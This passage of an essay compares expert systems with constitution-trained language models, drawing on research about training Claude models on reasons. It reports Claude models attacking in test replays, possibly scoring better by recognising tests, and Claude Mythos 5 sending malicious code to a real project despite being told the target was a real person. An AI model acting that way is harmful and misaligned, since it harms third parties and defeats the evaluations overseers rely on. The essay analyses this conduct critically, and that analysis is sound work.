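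People also act against their principles, so the gap is not unique to machines. One kind of task is not enough to establish how often it occurs. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, which suggests that training can narrow the gap. But their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

There is better evidence that training on reasons can change behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas in which the model itself had to act. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behaved well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores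 but made no difference in separate audits.

That last result fits Bloomfield's complaint that rules derived from examples reproduce an expert's decisions without the reasons behind them. It also suggests why developers should be suspicious of good scores on familiar cases. But the best result came from fictional dilemmas, while the malicious code went to a real project, and nobody has shown that the same training would have prevented that attack.

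Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, was less optimistic seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over and others do not, but it suggests that their best results were not typical of what Anthropic could achieve by the end of the year. Anthropic had little to gain from Lindsey's admission, which makes it more credible.

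### What a language model brings to the words

The comparison with expert systems holds for the parts that concern people. MYCIN's builders and Anthropic's researchers could have agreed that writing a value down does not settle how to apply it, that whoever chooses the raters or specialists affects the result, and that success on cases like the old ones is a poor guide to performance on different ones.

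The comparison with expert systems fails when we consider what the machine contributes. If Sergot and colleagues had replaced "good character" with "condition 47" throughout the nationality program, it would have reached the same conclusions, because the words meant something only to its users. Claude would lose most of the guidance if Anthropic did the same to "honest" in its constitution. A language model has learned from millions of texts how people use the word, including how they argue about it, and it draws on this to interpret the principle.

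Kutasov and colleagues found that training on reasons helped, even in situations the reasons did not describe. This limits how far Collins's regress of rules applies to language models. If a model had no prior understanding of the words, adding explanations to its principles should be as futile as adding rules to an expert system. The models must already have understood the words well enough to use the explanations, even if they acquired that understanding by reading and not by living among people.

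Mistakes are also harder to diagnose and fix when a model interprets its values for itself. When the nationality program made a mistake about abandoned babies, its builders could find the faulty rule and replace it. A developer who changes a sentence in a constitution cannot be sure what else will change in the model's behavior, and the model's explanation of an action may not describe what caused it.

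The nationality program also made its gaps visible by prompting the user, or attaching a condition to its answer, whenever it reached a term it could not apply. A language model can decide what counts as good character and continue without mentioning the decision. Developers can train it to state such decisions or refer them to a person, much as Sergot's team left the special circumstances to the minister. But the model must still recognise when a decision needs someone else's judgement, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked the software project even when the researchers had told it that the target was a real, unrelated person.
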